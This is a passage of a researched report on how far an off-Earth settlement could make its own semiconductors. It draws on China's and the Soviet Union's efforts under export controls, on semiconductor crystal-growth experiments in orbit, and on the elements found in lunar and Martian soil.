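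Huawei has used both of those larger sizes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports that Huawei's 2025 processor joined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and that its successor, the Ascend 950, joins two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei switched to smaller pieces to get more working chips from each wafer.

Analysts disagree about how well SMIC's newest process works. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, estimates that around 20% of the chips from SMIC's newest processes work, and reports that Chinese AI chip designers, including Huawei, mostly use an older 7 nm process. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) calls the newest process unsuitable for large AI chips. But Epoch AI lists Huawei's Ascend 950 as a product of that process, and one version was in mass production by early 2026. Both could be right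 if Huawei, under embargo, accepts yields that a TSMC customer would refuse. A settlement under embargo would have the same reason to accept low yields.

SemiAnalysis put SMIC's output at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, which is several times what TSMC's Arizona fab started with. Demand is even greater, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 companies competing for these wafers. According to TrendForce, import restrictions on equipment and spare parts leave SMIC little room to expand. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend processor.

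Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Because each Huawei chip is much weaker, the 1.5 million will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, got the same share for 2026, even though it deliberately assumed a higher output of two million chips. It estimates that the share was about 5% in 2025 and will fall to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei can add production.

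Epoch AI thinks memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 probably use a slower kind that Chinese firms can produce in bulk, and the remaining 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in. These firms had stockpiled more than ten million foreign memory stacks before the controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them up in 2026. The stockpile therefore gave China about two years' supply while its own producers were only beginning to replace foreign memory.

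The controls are therefore keeping China behind the frontier in compute, but they are much less effective at limiting the absolute amount it has. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors from 2022. That equals roughly 390,000 of the B200s used for comparison earlier, which would draw about 0.4 gigawatts. A single developer with all these chips could in principle train very capable models, but Huawei has to divide them among many customers.

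### Copying the lithography machines

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. According to Jacobs's account of the report, the machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and is far heavier than ASML's, which weighs 180 tonnes. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Its builders took parts from older, second-hand ASML machines and some from used Nikon and Canon equipment. Their greatest difficulty was the mirrors. The Changchun institute leading this work had passed EUV light through a working optical system, but with less accuracy and consistency than Zeiss achieves.

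In the autumn of 2026 a different team, the startup Langdao Silex, founded by Tsinghua University alumni, exhibited an EUV light source without switching it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company claims more than 15 watts of EUV light, over 100 hours of continuous running, and a product within three to five years. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*.

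Langdao also claims that 90% of the light source's components are Chinese. Its staff said in World Journal's *打破壟斷？中國國產EUV光源樣機現身 但落實應用還早* that the other 10% are mainly key parts whose import is blocked, and that the Chinese versions are less stable. A settlement beyond Earth could likewise make almost everything it needs and still depend on imports.

ASML's demonstration machines had light sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and its customers began volume production with 250-watt sources in 2018. The same eleven-year gap after the Shenzhen prototype would put Chinese volume production in 2036. Chinese engineers know that the design works and have ASML parts to study, which should save time, but ASML had the advantage of Zeiss's mirrors from the start.

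*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. His doubts are consistent with the insiders' estimate of 2030, because a prototype can print a working chip years before a machine is fit for a factory.

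China's DUV machines are nearer to use. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned firm founded in 2023 that had absorbed teams from SMEE and another lithography company. The firm reportedly plans to go from about five machines in 2026 to 20 in 2027, a small fraction of ASML's output. Potkin's source expects the machines to need more testing, and JP Morgan analysts say a factory also needs them to stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

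SMEE makes simpler "dry" DUV machines, which have air instead of water between lens and wafer and print coarser patterns. According to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026), SMEE claimed in November 2026 that these machines had processed more than ten million wafers in Chinese fabs. Nobody outside China appears to have checked the claim. If it is true, China can already replace one kind of lithography machine that a settlement would need for the coarser layers of its chips.

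### The Soviet Union

The Soviet effort lasted longer and failed. In January 1950 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee that coordinated their controls on strategic exports. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how the Soviet side got round the controls through trade, student exchanges and scientific conferences, as well as illegal dealers. The agency expected it to go after complete microelectronics processes and equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982).

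After 35 years of export controls, the Soviet Union was four to six years behind the United States in microprocessors and three to five years behind in memory chips, according to *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a declassified CIA assessment. Most Soviet microprocessors were based on American designs, which Soviet engineers adapted to what their own factories could make. Where the CIA could identify the original, the Soviet copy came four to seven years later.

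Copying American chips kept the Soviet Union behind, because engineers could begin only when they had a chip to copy, and by the time their factories could produce it, American firms were selling the next one. For example, Soviet factories probably had samples of a 64-kilobit memory chip in the early 1980s. By late 1984, American and Japanese firms were producing chips with four times that capacity, which the CIA did not expect from Soviet factories until the late 1980s.

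The CIA blamed much of the lag on the way the Soviet economy worked. Managers sacrificed quality to meet quotas and gained little by taking risks. Secrecy kept institutes from learning of each other's work, and some designers produced chips that factories could not make without a redesign. A much later Asia Times commentary also cites anti-Jewish purges at Zelenograd, the centre of Soviet microelectronics, and puts the lag at seven to ten years by the late 1980s. A settlement might avoid all of these faults.

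A small fab on Mars could hardly avoid another cause of low yield on the CIA's list, low volume, and would learn from its mistakes as slowly as Soviet plants did. American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to mass production, which let them quickly find the steps that caused rejects. Companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. From fragmentary evidence, the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which would be 60,000 to 600,000.

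The CIA judged that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military and civilian projects. Other users, including the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe, faced shortages. As in China today, the controls kept the country behind its rivals but did much less to deny it particular capabilities.

### Know-how that no drawing contains

Experienced engineers know things about a machine that they have never written down, such as how to align a mirror or which odd reading comes before a breakdown. This tacit knowledge usually passes from one person to another as they work together. An embargo on goods can keep a country from getting it even when the drawings are available.

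China recruited engineers who had worked at ASML and TSMC. People involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered overseas specialists signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light-source technology. In 2017, SMIC had made Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, its co-chief executive.

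The Shenzhen laboratory is also trying to create such knowledge from scratch. Jacobs describes about 100 young engineers who take apart EUV and DUV components and put them back together while cameras record their workstations. They receive a bonus when they reproduce a part. Recordings like these capture some tacit knowledge in a form that a settlement could copy and take along.

Using the chips also takes know-how. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's processors but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers sent to help, and went back to Nvidia's chips. A settlement that designed its own processors would also have to write and debug the software that makes thousands of them work together.

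One Soviet purchase from Japan shows roughly what happens when a buyer gets everything at once. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan, Armenia, for plated-wire memory, an older type that stored data on magnetically coated wires. The contract included documentation detailed enough for the Soviets to build more such factories. The plant had a capacity of 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of capacity.

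According to the CIA's account, the shortfall was caused by the poor quality of Soviet metals, not by the Japanese equipment. A settlement that refined its own metals from regolith could have the same problem even with perfect machines. The technology was also already outdated when it arrived, since the Japanese firm stopped making plated-wire memory that same year.

### How a settlement would compare

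China had at least four advantages that a settlement would lack or have only in part. The most obvious is people. Thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country work on the EUV project. Even a settlement of several thousand people would need most of its residents for other work.

China also had fabs in operation before the controls tightened, and its engineers can buy used lithography machines at auction, some through Alibaba's website, and strip them for parts. A settlement would have only the machines that had landed before an embargo began, and could strip only its own spares.

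Most important, China legally imports a great deal of chip-making equipment. It accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, and Sterling reports that the company expects about €9 billion in sales there for the full year. Eight years after the first EUV restrictions, China still buys most of its new chip-making equipment abroad. Bernstein Research, cited in Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, estimates that Chinese toolmakers hold 28% of their home market for wafer-making equipment in 2026 and could reach 52% in 2028.

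A settlement might have some advantages over the Shenzhen engineers, who had to take machines apart because ASML would not explain them. If it bought its machines openly, it would have the manuals and could have trained its staff at the factory. If a large company on Earth owned the settlement, the company's engineers could monitor the fab's data by radio and advise on repairs for as long as their government allowed it. The owner could also plan for an embargo years ahead, choose machines that are easy to maintain and send duplicates. If AI becomes good enough at engineering, it could make up for some of the missing people.

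These advantages would help more with running and repairing the settlement's existing machines than with building new ones. Even if ASML cooperated, the settlement would not get the drawings that ASML's suppliers keep. AI engineers would also need pure materials and precise equipment for their experiments, just as the plant in Yerevan needed them for production.

Huawei took three years to return to 7 nm. That is a fair lower limit on the time a settlement with a DUV fab would need to make more advanced chips with it, though SMIC could still buy some spare parts and materials from abroad. For EUV machines, China's experience suggests at least ten to twelve years from the cut-off to a first working chip, and considerably longer to volume production. Anyone who expects a settlement to be faster has to explain what it would have that China lacks. The most plausible answer is AI systems that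 do engineering, but neither the Chinese nor the Soviet case provides any evidence about them.

Neither case gives an upper limit on how long catching up takes, because the Soviet Union never caught up and China has not finished. Both cases also involve large states with strong military reasons to succeed, so they are little evidence of how a company or a small colony would behave, or whether it would try at all.

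The largest gap in the evidence is that no sizeable chip industry has had to operate without foreign machines, spare parts and materials all at once. China may come closer to that position. The US Congress is debating a bill that could stop ASML's remaining exports of immersion DUV machines to China. If it passes, the performance of SMIC's existing machines over the following years would be better evidence about a settlement's prospects than anything available now.

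## Crystal-growing experiments in orbit

Researchers have grown semiconductor crystals in orbit since 1973, and several startups now hope to sell them. These experiments are the only direct tests of any chipmaking step beyond Earth, but no published experiment has produced a working chip in orbit. Most yielded small pieces of materials that AI processors do not use, or use only as thin films, and the furnaces and raw materials came from Earth.

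### What weightlessness changes

When a crystal freezes out of a melt, it copies the arrangement of atoms in its seed. On Earth, the hotter parts of the melt expand and rise while the cooler parts sink. This circulation, called convection, makes the temperature at the freezing surface fluctuate, so the crystal's growth rate varies, and with it the number of impurity atoms the crystal takes up. This leaves microscopic bands called striations, and transistors built on different bands would behave slightly differently.

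Gravity also tends to make the heavier element in an alloy sink, so one end of the crystal contains more of it than the other. The weight of the melt presses it against the container, which lets impurities in. The crystal and container shrink by different amounts as they cool, so a crystal that sticks to the wall comes under strain. This strain produces dislocations, which are lines along which the rows of atoms do not match up.

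In orbit, convection nearly stops, the elements stay mixed, and the melt can pull away from the wall. Crystals grown there should therefore have fewer striations and dislocations and a more even composition.

One kind of flow, Marangoni convection, can still stir a melt in weightlessness, though. Surface tension is higher where a liquid is cooler, and the difference drags liquid along the surface. This requires a free surface, which a melt acquires when it pulls away from its container. In *Determining the Critical Marangoni Number in a Germanium Float-Zone Under Microgravity*, Schaar, Borham and colleagues (2026) aim to find how strong this flow can get in molten germanium before it becomes unsteady.

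Crystal growers can also suppress convection on Earth. AIP's *Simulating microgravity conditions for crystal growth* (2026) describes doing this in molten germanium with a strong magnetic field, and calls growth in space too expensive for industry. A settlement in orbit would have no extra shipping costs for growing crystals in weightlessness, but this would matter only if it needed better crystals.

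### Thin films in orbital vacuum

Some of the best-known experiments used the vacuum of orbit more than its weightlessness. In molecular beam epitaxy, a heater evaporates elements such as gallium and arsenic in a near-perfect vacuum, and their atoms settle on a wafer one layer at a time. Stray gas molecules settle there too, so the quality of the vacuum limits the purity of the film.

The vacuum in low orbit is too poor for growing these films. At the space station's altitude, the pressure of the remaining air is roughly a hundred times higher than in a good laboratory chamber. In the 1990s the University of Houston addressed this with the Wake Shield Facility, a steel disc 12 feet (3.7 metres) across that a space shuttle released into orbit. The disc travelled at nearly 8 kilometres a second, several times faster than the air molecules around it, so it pushed them aside and left a better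 vacuum behind it, where the films grew on its rear face.

The disc flew in February 1994, September 1995 and November 1996. According to the university, the first two flights produced films of gallium arsenide and aluminium gallium arsenide of record purity, and the third produced material for making devices. The university describes the combination of vacuum and pumping speed as thousands of times better than in the best chambers on Earth. After the second flight, Alex Ignatiev, who directed the programme, said the vacuum alone was nearly 100 times better.

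The peer-reviewed account of the third flight is more restrained. Freundlich et al. (2000), in *Photoluminescence of GaAs grown by metallorganic molecular beam epitaxy in space ultra-vacuum*, measured the light that cooled gallium arsenide films from that flight emitted when illuminated. Impurities leave characteristic lines in this light, and the spectra were "typical" of high-purity material. Laboratories on Earth also grow high-purity gallium arsenide, so the result shows that the method works in orbit, not that it works better there. It also does not refute the record, which concerned films from earlier flights.

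NASA's money for the programme ran out at the end of 1997. The university licensed the facility to the company SPACEHAB and planned a fourth flight for 2001 to provide samples that industry could compare with its own. The flight never took place, and the comparison has still not been made.

Russia has returned to the idea. According to *أشباه الموصلات المصنعة في الفضاء* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Arabic, two cosmonauts mounted a small growth machine called Ekran-M on the outside of the space station on 16 October 2025. Twelve days later they removed a cassette of six wafers coated with gallium arsenide and put in a clean one for a second run. The machine follows a fixed programme and, to save weight, lacks the instruments that a laboratory on Earth would use to watch the film grow. Its designers also had to keep molten gallium, which gravity holds in place on Earth, from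 floating out of the crucible as droplets. The Rzhanov Institute of Semiconductor Physics in Siberia, which developed the machine, has yet to show that the films are any good.

The American startup Besxar, which plans to fly wafers on SpaceX boosters, made its first flight on 5 July 2026. Semiconductor Today's *Besxar completes inaugural flight with SpaceX* reports that two canisters rose to about 71 miles (114 kilometres) and landed about 11 minutes after liftoff. They carried finished wafers of gallium nitride on sapphire, silicon and other materials to test whether a canister could expose them to vacuum while keeping out dirt, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Besxar completes first Space flight*. None of the wafers cracked or warped. Nexithon Technologies' *Besxar's Orbital Bet* (2026) says that nothing was manufactured on the flight, and that it was the first of twelve under contract.

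Nexithon Technologies also writes that the canisters spent eleven minutes above the edge of space, but the whole flight lasted eleven minutes. A booster that coasts over a peak of 114 kilometres stays above 100 kilometres for only about two minutes. Molecular beam epitaxy usually grows a film at about a thousandth of a millimetre an hour, or about 30 nanometres in two minutes. The air pressure at that height is also hundreds of thousands of times higher than in a laboratory growth chamber. Besxar may have a faster process and a way to improve the vacuum, and its next flights should show whether it does.

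For a settlement on the Moon, the vacuum experiments matter more than the weightless ones. At night the natural pressure at the Moon's surface is lower than in most laboratory chambers, so a lunar fab could grow films there without a shield, as long as gas leaking from its own buildings and rockets did not spoil the vacuum.

### Silicon–germanium on the space station

The most thoroughly documented recent experiment is Hicari-II, which the Japanese space agency JAXA ran in its laboratory on the space station. It grew crystals of an alloy of silicon and germanium in roughly equal parts. Chipmakers already deposit thin films of this alloy on silicon wafers to make faster transistors, but large crystals are very hard to grow because the two elements separate as the melt freezes. JAXA's *Study of Silicon-Germanium Crystal Growth in Microgravity* (2023) lists infrared lenses and electrical devices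 as the intended uses.

The team places a disc of germanium between two pieces of silicon and melts it. Silicon dissolves into the melt on one side and the alloy freezes out on the other, so the molten zone moves slowly through the sample. On Earth, convection stirs the zone, which limited crystals made this way to 2 mm across, according to *Contactless processing of SiGe-melts in EML under reduced gravity*. Kinoshita, Arai and colleagues (2015) reported in *SiGe crystal growth aboard the international space station* that one of four runs in orbit in 2013 and 2014 produced a crystal 10 mm across and 9.2 mm long, with 49.8 ± 2.5% germanium throughout.

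Hicari-II doubled the crystal's diameter to 20 mm. A sealed cartridge of silicon and germanium was launched in February 2021 and returned in May 2022. *Increasing SiGe crystal growth rate utilizing microgravity*, by Arai, Kinoshita and colleagues, reports that the furnace grew a crystal 18.8 mm long in 150 hours, an average of 0.125 mm an hour. A piece of that size weighs about 23 grams. Only the first 2 mm or so, about a tenth of its length, was a single crystal. The rest froze as many small crystals pointing in different directions, which would be useless as a wafer. Arai and colleagues note that the growing surface became more disturbed than any seen in silicon–germanium grown on the ground.

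The team measured the crystal's growth rate by raising the furnace temperature by half a degree or one degree at twelve known moments. Most of these steps left a faint stripe in the crystal. Back on Earth, the researchers cut the crystal open, photographed the stripes with an electron microscope and divided the distances between them by the times between the corresponding steps. The crystal had grown at 0.20 mm an hour near the start, faster than the 0.16 predicted by the theory for this method. After 30 hours it had slowed to 0.11.

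Arai and colleagues trace the fast start to a small gap between the silicon seed and the carbon cell around it. Marangoni convection in the gap dissolved extra silicon from the edge of the seed. The furnace also ran a few degrees too hot at first and then cooled, so the melt beside the crystal held more silicon than it could keep dissolved. Convection would have dispersed the surplus on Earth, but in orbit it stayed beside the crystal and froze quickly. The growing surface broke up into 93 small ridges before it smoothed out.

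JAXA's *Why Do Crystals Grow Faster in Space?* (2026) suggests that growers might create such a surplus on purpose to speed up growth. The gain so far is modest. JAXA reports that the crystal grew about 20% faster than on Earth a few hours into the run, but no faster after some tens of hours. Arai and colleagues also point out that silicon–germanium grown this way forms 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than pure silicon. At the average speed of Hicari-II, a metre-long crystal would take eleven months to grow.

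Another recent crystal suggests that growth in orbit can work better with other materials. *InAsSb single crystal with compositional homogeneity grown in outer space* describes a crystal of indium, arsenic and antimony, an alloy mainly of interest for infrared detectors. The boundary between seed and crystal was almost flat, whereas it bulged in the silicon–germanium grown on the station. A curved boundary strains the crystal and makes its composition uneven from centre to edge.

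### What fifty years of crystals add up to

*A meta-analysis of semiconductor materials fabricated in microgravity* (Wilkinson, Brewer and colleagues, 2024) covers reports on 160 semiconductor crystals grown in orbit between 1973 and 2016. Of the 140 with usable data, 86% were better in at least one respect than crystals grown on Earth.

| Measure | Crystals with data | Better in orbit |
|---|---|---|
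| Size | 46 | 57% |
| Even composition | 89 | 83% |
| Structure (fewer defects) | 99 | 85% |
| Performance | 41 | 83% |

The headline figure of 86% is weaker than it looks. The 140 crystals received 275 verdicts, about two each, so if every verdict had been a coin toss, up to three-quarters of the crystals would have been judged better in at least one respect. The separate rates for composition and structure are harder to explain by luck, and they match physical predictions. But researchers are more likely to publish successes, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge, and each research team decided for itself what counted as an improvement.

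Experimenters usually compare a space-grown crystal with one they grew on Earth in the same equipment. The Earth-grown crystal is easy to beat, because furnaces built for spacecraft are small and growers on Earth have no reason to use them. *Microgravity protein crystallization*, a review of a neighbouring field, argues that a stricter test would compare the space crystal with the best ever grown on Earth by any method. Fifty years of research have shown that weightlessness often improves a given recipe, but not that it produces better material than the semiconductor industry's best.

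One Chinese experiment went further towards a chip than the rest. Wilkinson and colleagues quote a team that made simple switching circuits from gallium arsenide crystals grown in orbit. The circuits outperformed the best that the same laboratory had made from Earth-grown wafers. This is evidence that a crystal from orbit can become a working device, but all the work after crystal growth took place in an ordinary laboratory on Earth, and the comparison was only with that laboratory's own products.

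### United Semiconductors and Varda

United Semiconductors, an American company, grows crystals and films of semiconductor alloys on the space station. O'Neill (2025), in *United Semiconductors and Varda Space Industries Explore New Frontiers*, reports that the company sent up a new experiment in the autumn of 2025. The company also agreed to make semiconductor materials over several flights with Varda, which builds small unmanned capsules that return to Earth.

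Voyager Technologies' *Scaling Semiconductor Manufacturing in Space through Strategic Industry Leader Partnerships* (2026) claims more uniform material, higher yields and better devices for United Semiconductors' crystals, but gives no masses, sizes or defect counts. Voyager is also not an impartial source, because it is developing Starlab, the commercial space station on which United Semiconductors has reserved room. Semiconductor Today's *Starlab secures payload reservation from Elethron* reports a similar booking by another crystal company in October 2026. These reservations show that companies expect the work to continue, but not how good the crystals are.

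Varda has at least shown that an uncrewed capsule can make something in orbit and bring it home. In 2024 it returned crystals of ritonavir, an antiviral drug. The capsule that landed in South Australia on 19 May 2026 carried heat-shield experiments for NASA and other American agencies, according to SASIC's *Touch down fourth capsule lands at Koonibba Test Range*. Varda has published no results from a semiconductor flight.

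### What ForgeStar-1 did

ForgeStar-1, a satellite from the British company Space Forge, went into orbit on 27 June 2025 with a growth chamber the size of a microwave oven. At the end of December its furnace reached 1,000 °C and produced plasma, according to SatNews (2025). By March 2026 it had done so more than 100 times, according to Space Forge's *ForgeStar-1* (2026). Some trade reports have credited the company with making chips in orbit and bringing them back, but neither Space Forge nor the European Space Agency supports this.

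Plasma breaks up gases so that their atoms can settle on a surface and build a crystal. ESA says the ForgeStar-1 test confirmed that a satellite can create and control the conditions for growing a crystal from gas. Neither ESA nor the company's announcement mentions a crystal having been grown. *'A completely new manufacturing frontier'*, a news report on the test, says that ForgeStar-1 will only try out the equipment. The gas came from Earth in a high-pressure tank made in Britain, according to Ex Terra JSC's *UK Space Supply Chain Strength Demonstrated in ForgeStar-1 Mission*.

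The satellite could not have brought anything back. Joshua Western, Space Forge's chief executive, wrote that it "was never designed to return" and would burn up in the atmosphere after testing a prototype heat shield. The confusion may come partly from ESA's €2 million contract with the company, which covers the design, launch and return of the first operational vehicle. SatNews puts commercial return missions in the late 2020s.

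Other press coverage overstates the result more subtly. The News International's *From Earth to orbit* credits the company with a method of making crystal seeds in space. In Scientific American's *The Push to Make Semiconductors in Space Just Took a Serious Leap*, Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says the test shows that machines alone can manufacture semiconductor crystals in space. The test showed that a machine can make the plasma, a necessary step, but the company has not yet made crystals in space.

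### Claims of purity

Western has said that Space Forge's work allows it to make semiconductors "up to 4,000 times purer" in space than on Earth. Since ForgeStar-1 produced no crystal, this is a forecast. Neither Wilkinson et al. nor Freundlich et al. found an improvement close to that size.

The claim also fits poorly with the business plan. Space Forge intends to bring seeds back and enlarge them at a research centre in Wales (Space Forge, 2026). Semiconductor Today's *Space Forge selects Texas A&M University System as manufacturing base* describes a first step towards similar work in Texas. A crystal grown from a good seed can inherit the seed's orderly arrangement of atoms but not its purity, because the new material takes its impurities from the furnace and gases on Earth. If the seeds prove valuable, it will be because they have few dislocations.

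This could matter a great deal for gallium nitride, silicon carbide, aluminium nitride and diamond, the materials Space Forge has chosen. Gallium nitride films on sapphire or silicon typically have hundreds of millions of dislocations per square centimetre. Better crystals would improve radio transmitters and power supplies, and a settlement would need spare parts for both. But AI processors consist mostly of silicon, and for decades their makers have been able to buy silicon wafers with practically no dislocations.

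Extra purity would do little for processors either. *Naturally occurring ³²Si and low-background silicon dark matter detectors* (2017) describes how growers on Earth already make purer silicon without a container. They melt a narrow band of a silicon rod and move this molten band along the rod, carrying impurities with it. Surface tension holds the molten silicon in place. Radiation detectors use this silicon, but most chips use less pure silicon grown from a quartz crucible, partly because oxygen from the crucible neutralises other impurities and improves how the wafer behaves when heated. Chipmakers then add foreign atoms by doping, up to about one in 500 in parts of each transistor, some two million times the concentration allowed in the starting silicon.

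Low gravity could still help a settlement make ordinary wafers. On Earth, the molten band collapses under its own weight if it is too large. It could be wider in weaker gravity, so a lunar fab might grow full-sized silicon crystals without the quartz crucibles that depend on a mine in North Carolina. Nobody has tried this at a useful size. *Six Hypotheses for Accelerating the Lunar Economy* lists the growth speed and defect rate of silicon wafers made on the Moon as open questions.

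### From raw material to processor

The experiments in orbit cover only a small part of the way from quartz to a finished processor.

| Experiment | What it made in orbit | Stage of chipmaking | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake Shield, 1994–96 | Gallium arsenide and related films | One film on a finished wafer | Spectra typical of high purity |
| Hicari-II | 23 g of silicon–germanium, a tenth of its length a single crystal | Crystal growth | Size, speed, composition |
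| Ekran-M, 2025 | Gallium arsenide films on six wafers | One film on a finished wafer | None yet on quality |
| United Semiconductors | Alloy crystals and films | Crystal growth, films | General claims only |
| ForgeStar-1, 2025–26 | Plasma | Preparation for crystal growth | Temperature, number of runs |
| Besxar, July 2026 | Nothing | Carrying wafers | No cracks or warping |

The amounts are tiny, and the plans remain modest. Space Forge hopes to make enough material for 10,000 chips on each mission with a larger satellite. If each chip were 5 mm on a side, all 10,000 would fit on about eight 200 mm wafers. The same area would hold about 300 AI processors the size of the V100, even if the material were suitable for them. Via Satellite's *Space Is Coming for Silicon*, an opinion article, sensibly concludes that orbit may become a laboratory for special materials but that an orbital fab will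 not replace TSMC.

### What would count as evidence

A crystal grown in orbit would be useful evidence about processor manufacturing if it were silicon, at least 100 mm across, and an independent laboratory had compared its defect counts with those of the best wafers on sale. Several such crystals in a row would show that one stage of chipmaking works without Earth's gravity. They would barely reduce Earth's leverage, since a settlement can stockpile blank wafers for years.

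A crude chip would be much stronger evidence if machines in orbit or on the Moon made it from a blank wafer and tested it there. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors with features about 10,000 nanometres wide. To copy it, the machines would have to repeat the whole cycle of steps on the same wafer, layer by layer, while controlling dust and vibration. The experiments so far have tested single steps, mostly on samples that didn't have to be aligned with an earlier layer.

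A useful test would make many batches of such chips, because the share that worked would show whether the process was under control. The weight of gases, resist and spare parts shipped from Earth for each wafer would show how much a settlement still depended on deliveries. Even with good results for a 1971 chip, a 28 nm processor would still be far off, since it has about a million times as many transistors and needs far finer lithography. But the results would provide the first measured starting point for estimates that now rest on guesswork.

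Space Forge, Besxar and the partnership of United Semiconductors and Varda plan to return their material to Earth for finishing, so all three could succeed commercially without anyone making a transistor in space.

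## Tests of making materials and parts from lunar and Martian soil

The crystal growers in orbit brought their silicon, germanium and gases from Earth, but a settlement on the Moon or Mars could dig up its own raw materials. It would probably make oxygen first, because rockets burn so much of it, and then bricks, glass, crude metals, solar cells and simple metal parts. Engineers have made most of these on Earth from simulant, an imitation of lunar or Martian soil. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, says it has made silicon pure enough for solar cells this way, but processors need silicon about ten thousand times purer.

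### Which elements are where

Oxygen and silicon make up about two-thirds of lunar regolith by weight. *Mining technologies dig up resources for life on the moon* (ASCE, 2026) puts oxygen at about 40%, and *From moon dust to moon colonies* (Marks, 2026) puts it at 45%. The dark plains also contain a lot of iron and titanium, and the bright highlands contain a lot of aluminium and calcium.

| Element | Use in a chip industry | Moon | Mars | Asteroids |
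|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, oxygen | Wafers, insulating films | Two-thirds of the regolith | Similar | Plentiful in stony ones |
| Iron, aluminium, titanium | Machine parts, wiring | Plentiful | Iron plentiful, no rich aluminium deposits known | Iron plentiful |
| Hydrogen | Water, process gas | Polar ice, traces elsewhere | Ice, water-bearing minerals | Water in some |
| Carbon | Resists, plastics, seals | About 100 parts per million, more in polar ice | Carbon dioxide in the air | Plentiful in dark, carbon-rich ones |
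| Nitrogen | Filling and flushing machines | Traces, some in polar ice | 2.7% of very thin air | Some |
| Chlorine, fluorine | Etching, refining silicon | Scarce | Chlorine plentiful in salts | Scarce |
| Copper | Wiring | About 10 parts per million | Probably in ores yet to be located | Traces |
| Nickel, cobalt | Alloys, magnets | Meteorite fragments | Meteorites | Plentiful in metallic ones |
| Boron, phosphorus, arsenic | Doping | Phosphorus in some rocks, traces of the others | Phosphorus, traces of the others | Traces |

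Scarcity matters less for some of these elements than the table suggests, because a fab uses them in tiny amounts. A heavy dose of boron puts about 13 millionths of a gram into a 300 mm wafer. At ten such doses per wafer, a fab processing 30,000 wafers a month would put about 50 grams of boron into its wafers each year. Even if its machines wasted 99% of the boron supplied, it would need only about 5 kilograms a year. The same fab would put roughly a tonne of copper a year into its chips' wiring. Collecting that much from ordinary lunar regolith would mean processing 100,000 tonnes, so importing and storing copper would be far easier.

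Nitrogen would be harder to supply. Fabs use it to keep air and moisture out of their machines, and a large fab on Earth can take more than 20 tonnes an hour from the air and release it after use. A fab on the Moon would have to capture and reuse nearly all of its nitrogen. A fab on Mars could extract nitrogen from the air, but it would have to compress an enormous volume because the air pressure is only 7 millibars, less than a hundredth of Earth's.

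### Does the Moon have everything?

Apollo samples and measurements from orbit have established what ordinary regolith contains. Much less is known about the polar ice, and the case for lunar self-sufficiency depends heavily on it. Metzger and colleagues write that the Moon "has every element needed for healthy industry", and they count on the ice for hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen. They plan to use these elements to make plastics and rubbers for gaskets, seals and insulators.

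Much of the evidence for carbon and nitrogen in lunar ice comes from a single impact in 2009, when NASA crashed a spent rocket stage into Cabeus, a dark crater near the Moon's south pole. A spacecraft following behind analysed the plume, and its measurements indicated that about 5.6% (± 2.9 percentage points) of the excavated material was water, with smaller amounts of carbon and nitrogen compounds. Measurements from one crater provide little evidence of how much ice other craters hold or how hard it would be to mine.

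According to Marks, Blue Origin intends to send two satellites, Oasis-1 and Oasis-2, into low orbit over the lunar poles to map hydrogen. They will detect hydrogen down to one metre by counting neutrons that cosmic rays knock out of the ground. The neutron counts would not show how much carbon or nitrogen is in the same ice.

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is more cautious about lunar resources. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes a lunar industry that recycles nearly all its chemicals and reaches full closure once it adds nickel, cobalt, tungsten and carbon from asteroids. Ellery proposes bringing this material to the Moon rather than building the factories on asteroids, because each asteroid offers only some of the resources and working in almost no gravity is difficult.

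Lunar regolith already contains asteroid metal from meteorites, which Ellery uses as a source of nickel, so the two positions differ mainly over carbon. If the polar ice is as rich in carbon as Metzger and colleagues believe, a lunar industry can do without carbon from asteroids. If the ice has little carbon, the industry would have to import carbon or process 10,000 tonnes of regolith for each tonne of it.

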